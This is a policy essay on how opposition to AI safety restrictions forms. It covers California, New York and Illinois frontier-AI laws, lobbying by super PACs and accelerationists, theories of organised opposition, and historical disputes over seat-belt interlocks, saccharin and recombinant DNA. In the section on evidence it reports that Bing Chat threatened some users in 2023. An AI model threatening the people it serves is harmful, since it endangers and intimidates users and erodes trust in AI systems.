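# Opposition to AI Safety Restrictions: How It Forms and Why Weak Arguments Do Not End It

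## Who opposes AI safety restrictions, and what counts as a weak argument

An AI safety restriction is a rule or agreed limit that makes developers test, disclose, delay or forgo AI work to reduce harm. The harms are mostly large ones, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without supervision, or escaping its developer's control. California, New York and Illinois have enacted restrictions on the largest developers since September 2025, and during 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said they would support slower development. Investors, trade groups, an online movement and politicians including President Trump have opposed the restrictions, a slowdown, or both. Both sides have made some good arguments and some poor ones.

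### From a published plan to a pause

Restrictions vary widely in what they demand. A duty to publish a safety plan, which California imposed in September 2025 with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), is among the mildest. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties.

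Such a company must write and publish a plan that explains how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what it does if the model could, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts, which in effect are the model) from theft. A catastrophe means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind. The developer chooses what goes into the plan, no official approves it, and the statute doesn't let the state hold back a model. But a large developer that breaks its own plan risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is under 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company of that size.

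A developer may publish a safety plan and not follow it. The law firm Akerman noted that neither the California nor the New York law yet had a clear mechanism for checking. Illinois tried to close this gap with Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to examine whether they follow their own plans. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the audits start on 1 January 2028. The public gets a redacted summary, and the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency get the full report. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call Illinois the first state to mandate independent audits of frontier developers. However, WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*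 (2026) reports that New York requires a single audit when a developer grows large enough to come under its law, so Illinois may be the first only to require annual audits.

An audit is a stronger restriction than a plan because someone other than the developer judges compliance. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to this outside judgment. WTOP News reported that the group feared the law would push private auditors into highly subjective decisions. The objection is weaker when developers write specific promises, such as running a named test before each release, because an auditor can check these against the company's records. It is stronger when they promise only "appropriate care", which gives the auditor very little to check.

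A pause in training goes further than either because it stops the work. Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, has pushed for a negotiated pause. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) described a deal in which the United States and China would stop training and releasing new models until both could ensure that leading AI cannot overtake human control. Companies can also delay their own work. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was delaying pretraining, the first long stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January.

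In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), asked for AI to improve more slowly, so that work on the risks has time to keep up. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". An open letter from more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies asks for even less. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, interpret it as a request to build the option of slowing automated AI research, in case it is needed. An argument against an indefinite worldwide halt may be right about Rice's freeze, but it barely applies to a six-week delay and may not apply to the letter at all.

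### Organised money, a movement, and the public

Strictly speaking, backlash is a hostile reaction to a restriction or a proposed one. In ordinary use, people apply the word to several groups without distinguishing between their different reasons and means for opposing restrictions.

Organised opposition consists of companies, investors, trade groups and campaign committees that spend money or staff time against restrictions. TechNet's work on the Illinois bill is a small example. A much larger one is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that launched in August 2025, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*. A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates, so it buys its own advertisements and leaflets. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions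 of dollars into 2026 election* puts the network's funds at $125 million, from donors including Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz.

This kind of political spending can work without any argument about AI. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) notes that one of the network's first advertisements, for a congressional candidate in Texas, praised American technology investment and the race against China but did not mention AI directly. Leading the Future advocates one federal framework in place of separate state laws and does not claim to oppose all regulation. The safety side also funds candidates. Scripps News found that a rival group, Public First Action, had raised $80 million for candidates who want more government oversight, half of it from Anthropic.

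Opinion is also divided within and between AI companies. Brockman helps fund Leading the Future, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says he supports a slowdown. Smaller firms such as Cohere, a Canadian start-up, oppose a slowdown because they expect the leading companies to profit from it.

The ideological movement is distinct from the industry, even where they share allies and funding. Its best-known strand is effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement for faster AI development, whose views people can hold without a stake in any company. In *Failing the Future*, Leicht uses "accelerationist" broadly enough to include Leading the Future, and identifies the camp's central demand as government non-interference. The clearest expression of that demand was a 2025 proposal in Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, with no federal law to replace state rules.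 Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* reported that the Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1.

People who want fast progress don't have to oppose every restriction, though. Leicht argues that those who want the rewards of advanced AI soon should back some rules now. He says stalling can delay regulation but gives the stallers no say in what the rules contain. When a serious incident comes, politicians will turn to proposals that other people wrote.

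Opposition to restrictions is hardest to find among the general public, but it does exist. In September 2026 four people who use AI products sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow development. NPR reported that they argued in part that a slowdown would delay improvements to their paid subscriptions. But a Gallup poll a year earlier, which Gold cites, found that 80 per cent of American adults favoured keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. The remaining fifth either disagreed or had no opinion.

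Popular anger at AI itself, over jobs, electricity bills and data centres, tends to produce demands for more regulation. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) calls this anger a "backlash", so headlines that use the word can refer to opposite pressures. By late 2026 the anger was having some effect on elections. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) describes candidates in Texas and Ohio who campaigned on unease about data centres and unseated Republicans that November. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the same election, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026).

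Not all opposition to data centres is support for AI safety restrictions. Someone angry about an electricity bill may have no opinion on independent audits, and may be content once the data centre goes to another county. But the two causes are sometimes combined. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* attributes to Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez a bill that would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress legislates against the dangers of AI. The bill has not become law.

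### How an argument fails

An argument for either side is weak if it misstates the rule, rests on an unsupported estimate, or would not support its conclusion even if its premises were true. The examples of these faults below are invented.

The claim that SB 53 forbids a start-up to train a model until the state grants it a licence is wrong, as anyone can confirm by reading the statute, which contains no licence requirement. Such errors can be honest. WTOP News, for instance, reported that the Illinois law counts $1 million in property damage as catastrophic, while the California law it mirrors sets the figure at $1 billion. If WTOP's figure is a mistake, an opponent who relied on it would be making an honest argument that still fails.

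"Annual audits will cost America 400,000 jobs by 2030" is a weak argument because it gives an estimate without a derivation. The number might be right, but readers can't tell which jobs were counted or what an audit was assumed to cost. The common complaint that state laws form a patchwork, a word that Levi and colleagues also use, describes a real difference. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and Illinois gives it 72 hours (both require a report within 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger). But a company that always reports within 72 hours meets both deadlines, so this difference seems to add little burden. Anyone who claims that the patchwork as a whole is ruinous needs a calculation to support the claim.

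Even if AI will help to find new cancer drugs, it does not follow that no developer should have to publish a safety plan, because publishing a plan does not stop anyone from looking for drugs. The argument also needs evidence that the requirement delays the research by an amount that matters. Such a delay is much easier to show for a long pause in training, and in that case the argument deserves a serious answer.

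Supporters of restrictions commit these faults too. Daniel Didech, the House sponsor of the Illinois bill, argued that the harms it covers are not theoretical, citing what he called the first AI-inspired mass shooting and the use of AI in an attack on a municipal water utility. The utility attack fits a law about cyberattacks reasonably well. The shooting fits only if it killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, the law's threshold for a catastrophe. Without a casualty count, the example shows that AI can do harm, but not whether this bill would address it.

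Whether an argument is weak does not depend on the motive of whoever makes it. Perplexity, an AI search company, told NPR that scepticism is in order whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its own market position. That is a good reason to examine the company's argument closely, and the same scrutiny should apply to a company that asks for no regulation. But a self-interested motive does not refute either company's argument.

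Some companies with an obvious interest in opposing a restriction have a strong argument against it. If a freeze held every developer at its present model, the developer with the strongest one would keep its advantage for as long as the freeze lasted, because customers prefer the strongest model they can get and rivals would have no way to catch up. David Bellamy, a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, told NPR that his institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. A freeze would preserve that gap just as both companies were looking to sell shares to the public. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, took the argument further, saying that firms that cannot compete on quality either sell themselves to the leader or close.

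The argument describes a kind of freeze that people have proposed. Its only estimate is modest and concerns the speaker's own laboratory, and its conclusion that an industry-wide freeze would entrench the leaders follows. It does not show that a freeze would be wrong on balance, since anyone who considers the danger great enough will accept less competition. A more interesting reply is to slow only the frontier and let the followers catch up. But the California legislature concedes in the opening findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks as well. Restricting the followers too would address that risk but reduce competition, and there is no obvious way to avoid this trade-off.

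The same argument has almost no force against a published safety plan, because SB 53 puts its heavier duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The strength of the objection that Chinese companies would overtake a slower America also depends on the restriction. It is a serious objection to a pause by the United States alone, and Amodei himself gives the prospect of authoritarian states building AI first as a reason not to stop. Rice's freeze would require China to join, so the dispute there is about whether China would agree and comply. Anyone who raises the objection against an annual audit needs to explain how the audit would delay American companies enough to matter.

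### Dates

- 2022: Effective accelerationism begins as an online movement.
- 29 September 2024: California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models.
- 1 July 2025: The US Senate votes 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws.
- August 2025: Leading the Future launches.
- 29 September 2025: California enacts SB 53.
- 6 July 2026: Illinois enacts SB 315.
- 12 September 2026: Dario Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*.
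- 3 November 2026: Democrats win both houses of Congress in the midterm elections.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei publishes the second part of his essay.

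## Theory: how opposition to a safety rule gets organised

A company can dislike a safety rule and do nothing about it. A campaign needs someone to pay for it, recruit allies and give them a reason to join. Since the 1960s, economists and sociologists have studied who does this and when. They mostly wrote about trade associations, farmers, protest movements and liquor laws, so applying their theories to AI is an inference.

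### Why five firms can out-lobby 100 million people

The economist Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that large groups usually won't act on a shared interest, although people often assume they will. The defeat of a rule is a collective good, meaning that everyone in the group benefits whether or not they contributed, so each member does best by leaving the work to others. The problem is worse in larger groups because each member's share of the gain is smaller, a few members are less likely to gain enough to do the work on their own, and organising everyone is harder.

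Suppose a rule would cost five AI firms $100 million each and bring 100 million people a benefit worth $10 each. The rule costs $500 million and is worth $1 billion. Suppose also that $20 million of lobbying by either side moves the chance of the rule passing by 50 percentage points, and that every dollar up to that sum does an equal share of the work. (The lobbying figures are as invented as the rule.)

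| Who pays | Stake | Return to the payer on one dollar | Return to the payer's whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | $100 million | $2.50 | $12.50 |
| One member of the public | $10 | $0.00000025 | $25 |

A dollar of lobbying is worth twice as much to the public as to the firms, but only the firms have a reason to spend it. One firm could pay for the whole $20 million campaign and expect to save $50 million. Olson calls such a group "privileged" because at least one member gains enough to act alone. If the campaign cost $80 million, no firm would pay for it alone, but if five firms split the cost, each would pay $16 million and expect to come out $34 million ahead. The firms would then be an "intermediate" group, small enough for each member to notice when another doesn't pay.

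The public is a "latent" group. If everyone gave 20 cents, each person would expect to gain $4.80 after costs. But no one person's 20 cents makes a noticeable difference, and people who give nothing still get the rule if enough others pay. Raising the benefit to $10,000 per person doesn't solve the problem, because each dollar would return only a fortieth of a cent to the person who gave it.

Latent groups can organise if they offer members something that non-members don't get. Olson's example is the American Farm Bureau, whose members got priority access to a government adviser on farming methods. A campaign for AI audits has few such benefits to offer.

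Olson's argument also implies limits to industry's power. Single industries lobby well because they contain few firms. Of 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Business as a whole is another latent group. The National Association of Manufacturers, which claimed to represent all business, drew about half its money from 5 per cent of its members and often failed to stop the laws it opposed. So a handful of frontier developers should be formidable opponents of a rule about frontier models, but American business as a whole should be much less effective against AI regulation in general. Olson also admitted that his theory was not much use for religious and philanthropic groups, which is a large gap here because many people on both sides of the AI dispute act from conviction.

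### How a rule with few paying backers can pass

Legislatures do pass rules like the one in the example, although Olson's logic alone implies that they hardly ever would. The political scientist James Q. Wilson explained why such rules pass in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) by sorting policies according to who bears the costs and who gets the benefits. The AI examples in this version of his table are not Wilson's.

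| | Costs fall on a few | Costs spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | Interest-group politics: a freeze that protects leading developers from smaller rivals | Client politics: a data-centre subsidy paid from general taxes |
| **Benefits spread over many** | Entrepreneurial politics: annual audits of the largest developers | Majoritarian politics: a long pause, if it delays medicines and growth for everyone |

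Most safety rules are examples of entrepreneurial politics. They pass when a politician, campaigner or journalist takes up the public's cause, often after a scandal or disaster, and gains votes or a reputation in return. The campaign then doesn't depend on small contributions from millions of people. Ralph Nader played this role for car safety in the 1960s.

Wilson was writing about costs and benefits as people perceive them, so opponents can gain support by changing those perceptions. If they persuade voters that an audit will delay cures for everybody, the dispute starts to look like majoritarian politics, and the firms no longer seem to be defending only themselves.

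### Money, messages and allies

In 1977 the sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald argued that movements arise when resources such as money, staff, offices and people's time are available, because discontent is too common to explain the timing. In their article, reproduced in the course reader *Social Movements Theory and Post Socialist Movements*, they criticised other sociologists for studying deprivation while ignoring the practical problems of running a movement. On this account, someone with resources founds an organisation, which hires skilled campaigners to find supporters. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society distinguishes a version of the theory in which wealthy outsiders supply the money and leadership from one in which ordinary members do. Leading the Future, the super PAC network, seems to fit the first version, while effective accelerationism, which began online, seems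 closer to the second.

AcaWiki's *Resource mobilization and social movements* quotes a hypothesis from McCarthy and Zald that the more an organisation depends on donations from scattered supporters, the more likely it is to recruit the people who would benefit from its cause "for strategic purposes" and leave the daily work to others. In an AI campaign, this could mean asking a patient or the founder of a small start-up to testify at a hearing.

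Companies can also buy this kind of participation from consultants, whom the sociologist Edward Walker studied in *Grassroots for Hire* (2014). The consultant searches for people likely to agree with the client, contacts them, and makes it easy for them to write or call. The client thus pays for the work that, in Olson's account, keeps individuals from acting. At an invented price of $20 a letter, 100,000 letters to legislators would cost $2 million, or 2 per cent of what one firm in the example stands to lose. The campaign becomes astroturf when it passes for spontaneous citizen action. Even then, the letter-writers may sincerely believe what they wrote, so exposing the sponsor helps legislators judge how much weight to give the number of letters but doesn't refute the arguments in them.

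Supporters also need a reason to act. David Snow and Robert Benford, also sociologists, argued in 1988 that a movement's frame must diagnose a problem, propose a remedy and call people to action. An opponent of AI restrictions might say that frightened officials are holding AI back (diagnosis), that Congress should replace the state laws with one light federal law (remedy), and that China will take the lead if Congress waits (call to action). A frame can recruit a few thousand committed activists without persuading the wider public, so researchers need experiments to find out whether it does both.

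Self-interest and conviction often work together. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) takes its title from the laws that closed American bars on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for them. Bootleggers (sellers of illegal liquor) supported them because the laws shut down their competition. Yandle, an economist, got the idea while reviewing regulations for the federal government in the 1970s, when he found that some industry representatives feared he might abolish costly rules. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, he called his theory "perhaps novel but crude".

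Yandle was explaining support for regulation, so the theory applies most directly to the safety side. A leading developer that would profit from a freeze is the bootlegger, and a researcher who fears a catastrophe is the Baptist. But opponents can form the same sort of coalition, such as an investor protecting their shares and a doctor who believes faster AI will save patients. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), by another economist, applies the theory to a period of deregulation and finds that the moral arguments that win can differ sharply between administrations.

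### When opponents organise, and how long they last

In a 1996 article, David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg gave three conditions for a countermovement to appear. The original movement must show signs of success, its aims must threaten some group's interests, and that group must find political allies. They expected such conflicts to last longest where government authority is divided, as in the United States. A side that loses in Congress can try a state legislature and, if it loses there, go to court or back to Congress.

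*Kontrahnutí v perspektivách sociologie sociálních hnutí* (Vidomus 2011), a Czech review of this research, counts their article among the field's founding works but notes that those works use "countermovement" in different ways. The encyclopedia entry *counter-movement* includes both spontaneous expressions of public feeling and fronts for interest groups. Because the definition is so broad, calling the opposition to AI restrictions a countermovement does not show who is behind it.

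*Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements* compared 26 American gun control groups with 29 gun rights groups. Both sides grew during policy fights and after events that drew attention to guns, but the side with steadier revenue sustained its growth for longer. Gun rights groups had more money and depended far less on dramatic events. These findings count against the idea that opposing movements mirror each other and support McCarthy and Zald's emphasis on resources. AI may turn out differently because large donors with a stake in AI companies fund campaigns on both sides, so a fall in the value of those companies could shrink both at once.

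### Asking for more evidence

Opponents of a safety rule can argue that nobody knows enough yet to justify it, without having to show that it would do harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a "deny and delay" strategy that industries used in disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. An industry promotes research that casts doubt on a risk, publicises the disagreement, and asks the government to wait until scientists settle it. Since science always leaves some questions open, the industry can keep making this request, and it avoids the cost of the rule in the meantime.

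The strategy works better when the industry controls the evidence. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and the company never published a report on what went wrong. Casper and colleagues add that direct evidence can mislead when disasters are rare. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine times before it broke apart during launch in 1986.

Some of their case is weaker. They print statements from a doctor testifying on tobacco in 1965, a climate sceptic in 1990 and members of Congress writing about AI in 2024, and invite readers to guess which is which. The statements sound alike, but someone with a good reason to wait would use much the same words. All four historical risks also turned out to be real, and because the list leaves out false alarms, readers can't learn from it how often waiting is a mistake.

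Asking for evidence before regulating is often right, because a badly understood rule can backfire. Yandle's example is the catalytic converter, which American regulators required in order to cut car emissions. It needed unleaded petrol, which cost more, so some drivers bought leaded petrol and ruined the converter, though Yandle gives no figures for how many. Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from "process" rules, which govern how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. They concede that limited understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

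Casper and colleagues criticise people whose views are close to their own. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors called for evidence-based AI policy in a 2024 article, but they asked for a high standard of proof only where a policy is "highly committal", and they also favoured incident reporting. Casper and colleagues object that five of the 17 had company ties that the article did not disclose. That is a fair complaint about disclosure, but it does not refute the article's argument. Casper and colleagues themselves call the burden of registering a model by mistake "practically negligible" without giving a cost estimate.

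The demand for more evidence is a strong argument against a long pause but a very weak one against a duty to report incidents, which would produce some of that evidence. It helps to ask people who make the demand what evidence would be enough and who should collect it. Opposing incident reporting because too few incidents are known is in effect asking for permanent delay.

### Predictions for AI

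These predictions are inferences from the theories, and of the work behind them, only Casper and colleagues' on manufactured doubt was about AI.

| Theory | Who moves first | What makes opposition grow | When it fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olson's logic | The few firms with most to lose | A higher cost per firm | The cost falls, or spreads over so many firms that each leaves lobbying to the rest |
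| Wilson's table | A politician or campaigner who wants the rule | A belief that everyone will bear the cost | Voters come to see the cost as the industry's own |
| Resource mobilisation | Whoever has money and staff | New donors, even if public opinion stays the same | The donors stop paying |
| Framing | Writers and activists | A message that fits what people already fear or hope for | Events discredit the diagnosis, as a serious AI accident might |
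| Countermovement theory | The safety side, whose progress provokes its opponents | Partial victories for safety, and political allies for opponents | One side wins decisively, or opponents lose their allies |
| Bootleggers and Baptists | A firm with profits at stake and an ally with a moral case | A moral argument that suits the administration in power | Firms that have paid to comply want their rivals to pay too |
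| Paid grassroots | Companies that hire consultants | A close vote | The vote is over |
| Manufactured doubt | Firms that a rule would cost | Growing evidence of harm | Regulators can collect evidence of their own |

Several of these predictions conflict. Effective accelerationism began in 2022, before any American state had imposed a safety law on frontier developers. That fits framing theory better than countermovement theory, unless the growing influence of people worried about AI counts as a sign of the safety side's success. Leading the Future launched in August 2025, the month after the Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws, which is roughly when countermovement theory predicts opposition would organise. But the firms' stakes had also risen by then, so Olson's theory explains the timing equally well. Telling the two apart would require a period when the stakes were high and the safety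 side was losing. Olson's theory predicts heavy lobbying in such a period, while Meyer and Staggenborg's countermovement theory predicts that opponents would relax.

Olson and Yandle can also seem to disagree about how large developers will respond to a rule. A developer should oppose a rule that only costs it money, but may support one that costs its rivals more, as Anthropic's funding of candidates who favour oversight might suggest. Either response fits some estimate of what the company stands to gain, so it supports neither theory unless someone makes that estimate before the company picks a side.

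The theories in this section do not predict which side will win. Kolb points out in *Protest and Opportunity* that scholars developed the theories of resources and framing to explain how movements emerge and develop, and that these theories are little help in explaining what movements achieve. The proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws would have been worth a great deal to a few large developers, but the Senate rejected it almost unanimously.

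## Historical cases: five earlier revolts against safety restrictions

Between 1974 and 2004 Americans defeated, weakened or got round restrictions on cars, sweeteners, gene splicing, experimental drugs and stem cells. These five disputes help test the theories of organised opposition, and enough time has passed to see which of the opponents' arguments were correct.

### The car that would not start

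In the early 1970s few Americans wore seat belts, although every new car had them. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a review that Congress requested, puts use at 12 to 15 per cent. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, therefore proposed in May 1970 to require "passive" protection, which works without any effort from the driver. The air bag was the most promising kind.

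The ignition interlock, which kept the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up, began as an industry alternative. *Safety Sells*, a history from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, describes how belt manufacturers proposed it at a public meeting that June. In August Ford announced that it was developing one. General Motors instead offered to fit air bags as standard by the autumn of 1974.

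On 27 April 1971 Ford's chairman, Henry Ford II, and its president, Lee Iacocca, complained to President Nixon about the air-bag rule. Nixon was secretly taping the meeting, and Frontline's *Nixon & Detroit* (2002) prints parts of the transcript. Henry Ford warned that federal requirements could add $700 or $800 to the price of a car within four years and drive buyers to foreign makers. Iacocca said that customers sent the company thousands of letters about repairs and none about safety.

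The $800 figure covered exhaust emissions and bumpers as well as safety. The Department of Transportation estimated that the air bag alone would cost $100 to $200 a car, or $1.5 to $2 billion a year by 1976. It expected the bags to save 600 lives in the first year and 5,500 in the tenth, when nearly every car would have them. At that annual cost, each life saved in the tenth year would cost roughly $270,000 to $360,000, before counting 200,000 disabling injuries avoided. Three days after the meeting, Nixon's aide John Ehrlichman told the Secretary of Transportation that the president wanted the order suspended.

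With the air bag delayed, NHTSA chose a stopgap, the interlock, which kept a car from starting until the front-seat occupants used their belts. From August 1973 every new car without passive protection had to have one. Occupants had to sit down before pulling out or fastening their belts, because many drivers had defeated earlier warning buzzers by leaving the belt permanently buckled behind them. The sensors were unreliable. According to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*, a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could stop the car from starting. Drivers also had to buckle up just to run the engine in the driveway.

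NHTSA had some warning of the trouble. The Transportation Research Board found only one study that the agency had funded before issuing the rule, a comparison of rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 56 per cent of trips in cars with interlocks, only slightly more than the 49 to 51 per cent in cars with a buzzer and light. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car.

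Motorists wrote to Congress in great numbers, apparently with little organising. Time's *Safety* reported that the mail impressed the House so much that it voted 339 to 49 to abolish the interlock requirement. President Gerald Ford signed the final bill in October 1974. In the White House's *Statement by the President* (1974), he called the interlock "an unacceptable governmental intrusion into the life of the individual". The law barred NHTSA from requiring interlocks or any buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds.

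The revolt also spread to air bags, which most of the letter-writers had never used. The House amendment would have made them optional, and *Time* noted that few members seemed to realise this during the debate. The final law let NHTSA require air bags but gave Congress 60 days to veto any such rule. The National Transportation Safety Board objected to this part of the bill. In a letter in the White House's *Enrolled Bill S. 355* (1974), it regretted the loss of safety but judged the rest of the bill worth having.

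The interlock made more people buckle up. Researchers who watched traffic at 138 sites found drivers wearing belts in 59 per cent of 1974 cars with interlocks, against 28 per cent of 1973 cars with only a buzzer and light. The gain shrank as drivers disconnected the device. The eight-second reminder that replaced it had no measurable effect. In a study of rental cars in Phoenix, 13.1 per cent of drivers wore lap and shoulder belts with the reminder and 12.8 per cent without it.

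NHTSA later estimated that each percentage point of belt use saves about 250 lives a year. At that rate, a lasting rise of 30 points across all cars would have saved about 7,500 lives a year. The true figure would probably have been lower, because many people disconnected their interlocks and the first people to buckle up tend to be safer drivers.

The opponents were therefore right that the device was clumsy and that NHTSA had barely tested it, but wrong if they thought it was useless. Their argument about liberty is a moral judgement that data on belt use can't settle. Still, the public did not oppose car safety in general. In a 1978 survey, people preferred automatic protection by two to one over policies that forced them to wear belts.

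States passed compulsory belt laws anyway. In 1984 the Secretary of Transportation, Elizabeth Dole, ordered carmakers to phase in automatic protection, but offered to drop the requirement if states with two-thirds of the population passed belt laws by 1989. Carmakers lobbied hard for the laws to escape the requirement, which put them on the same side as safety campaigners in a coalition of the kind Yandle described. Too few states passed laws in time to cancel the requirement, but belt use rose from about 14 per cent in 1984 to 75 per cent by 2002.

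NHTSA's *Technical Approaches To Increase Seat Belt Use* (2020) estimates that seat belts saved 14,955 lives in 2017. It also describes a gentler device that makes unbelted drivers wait about eight seconds before they can shift into gear. In a trial with 101 commercial drivers, belt use rose by 37 to 40 per cent. Congress allowed NHTSA in 2012 to accept interlocks as one way of meeting a standard, but the agency still could not require them in 2020.

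### Saccharin and the 800 cans

Saccharin fell under a much stricter rule, the Delaney clause of 1958, which required the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to ban any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. In March 1977, according to ChemistryViews, Canada's health minister told other governments about an Ottawa study in which large amounts of saccharin had given rats bladder cancer. He planned to remove it from soft drinks within four months. The FDA announced an American ban on 9 March and, as American Heritage points out, the law required it to. The FDA had already banned cyclamate, the main alternative, so people with diabetes would have had no low-calorie sweetener left.

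Opposition to the saccharin ban formed within days. *Time* counted at least half a dozen bills in the House in a single week, and reported that in some congressional offices two of every three letters and calls were about saccharin. The Calorie Control Council, a trade group for makers of diet food and drink, paid for advertisements against the ban. *Sack Saccharin—Defend Delaney* (Park, 1977), which supported the ban, conceded that it had stirred up many consumers as well as the food and drink companies.

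The opponents' best-known argument was that the rats had eaten a diet of 5 per cent saccharin, the equivalent of 800 cans of diet soda a day. This argument is weaker than it seems, because a small study needs high doses to detect a small risk. Suppose a sweetener causes cancer in 1 in 10,000 people who drink one can a day. A researcher who gave 100 rats the same relative dose would expect 0.01 cases of cancer, and so would almost certainly see none. At 800 times the dose, if the risk rises in proportion, about eight of the 100 rats would develop cancer.

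Toxicologists use huge doses so that a small risk will show up in a small number of animals. To answer the Canadian study, opponents had to show that saccharin acts differently at high doses than at low ones, or differently in rats than in people, and in 1977 nobody had shown either.

The FDA made a concession in April by offering to allow saccharin as tablets or powder but not in prepared food and drink. Congress wanted a larger concession, but few members wanted to rewrite the Delaney clause. A Senate aide told *Time* that members dreaded "voting how much cancer is to be allowed in food". Congress instead suspended the ban for 18 months, required a warning label, and then kept renewing the suspension.

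Later research gave opponents of the proposed saccharin ban better evidence. Diabetic Gourmet, drawing partly on the Calorie Control Council, attributes the tumours to very high doses of a sodium salt acting on the rat bladder, and says sodium salts of vitamin C and citric acid have similar effects. That is a weak source with an industry slant, but the federal government also changed its position. The FDA withdrew its proposed ban in 1991, according to the trade magazine Food Engineering, and in 2000 the government took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens.

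The opponents were right about saccharin, but they couldn't have known that from the number of cans. The same argument would have sounded just as convincing if the substance did cause cancer in people. They had a better argument against the Delaney clause, which did not let the FDA consider how saccharin caused the tumours or what people with diabetes would lose from a ban.

### Recombinant DNA and the promise of insulin

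Recombinant DNA research, which splices genes from one organism into another, is the case most like AI because the scientists themselves warned of a disaster that had not happened. Invention & Technology's *The Dna Dilemma* dates the worry to a conference in June 1973, soon after researchers had put frog genes into *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. The technique might enable bacteria to make insulin, but it might also produce a new germ.

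In 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and other leading biologists asked their colleagues to pause the recombinant DNA experiments that worried them most. Early the next year scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. Donald Fredrickson, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, soon had to turn this agreement into rules. His *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) quotes Philippe Kourilsky, a French biologist at the conference, who remembered the analysis of benefits and hazards as "locked up in concentric circles of ignorance".

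The NIH guidelines of 1976 applied to researchers with federal grants but not to private companies, which were already interested. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* noted that General Electric held three patents and that two universities had applied for their own. Towns began to make their own decisions. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held heated hearings on a laboratory that Harvard planned to build. The council asked for a halt of several months and appointed a panel of residents, who let the work go ahead in early 1977 under extra safeguards.

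By that spring many people in Washington assumed a federal law was coming, and members of Congress introduced 16 bills over the next few years. The toughest came from Senator Edward Kennedy. According to *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, his bill would have created a commission to license laboratories, inspect them, and fine scientists up to $10,000 a day for each violation. The article contrasted these powers with the research's potential benefits, and pointed out that scientists had just put the rat gene for insulin into bacteria.

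Universities and scientists led the opposition, though some of them wanted a federal law on terms they favored. The Harvard Crimson reported that Harvard lobbied for a preemption clause, which would override local rules, including those of Cambridge. When an amendment weakened the language on federal standards, Harvard withdrew its support for the bill. A committee chairman then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a new one. Some professors who believed that the public had a right to check their research kept quiet while the university lobbied. Academics thus lobbied for preemption before Leading the Future demanded it for AI.

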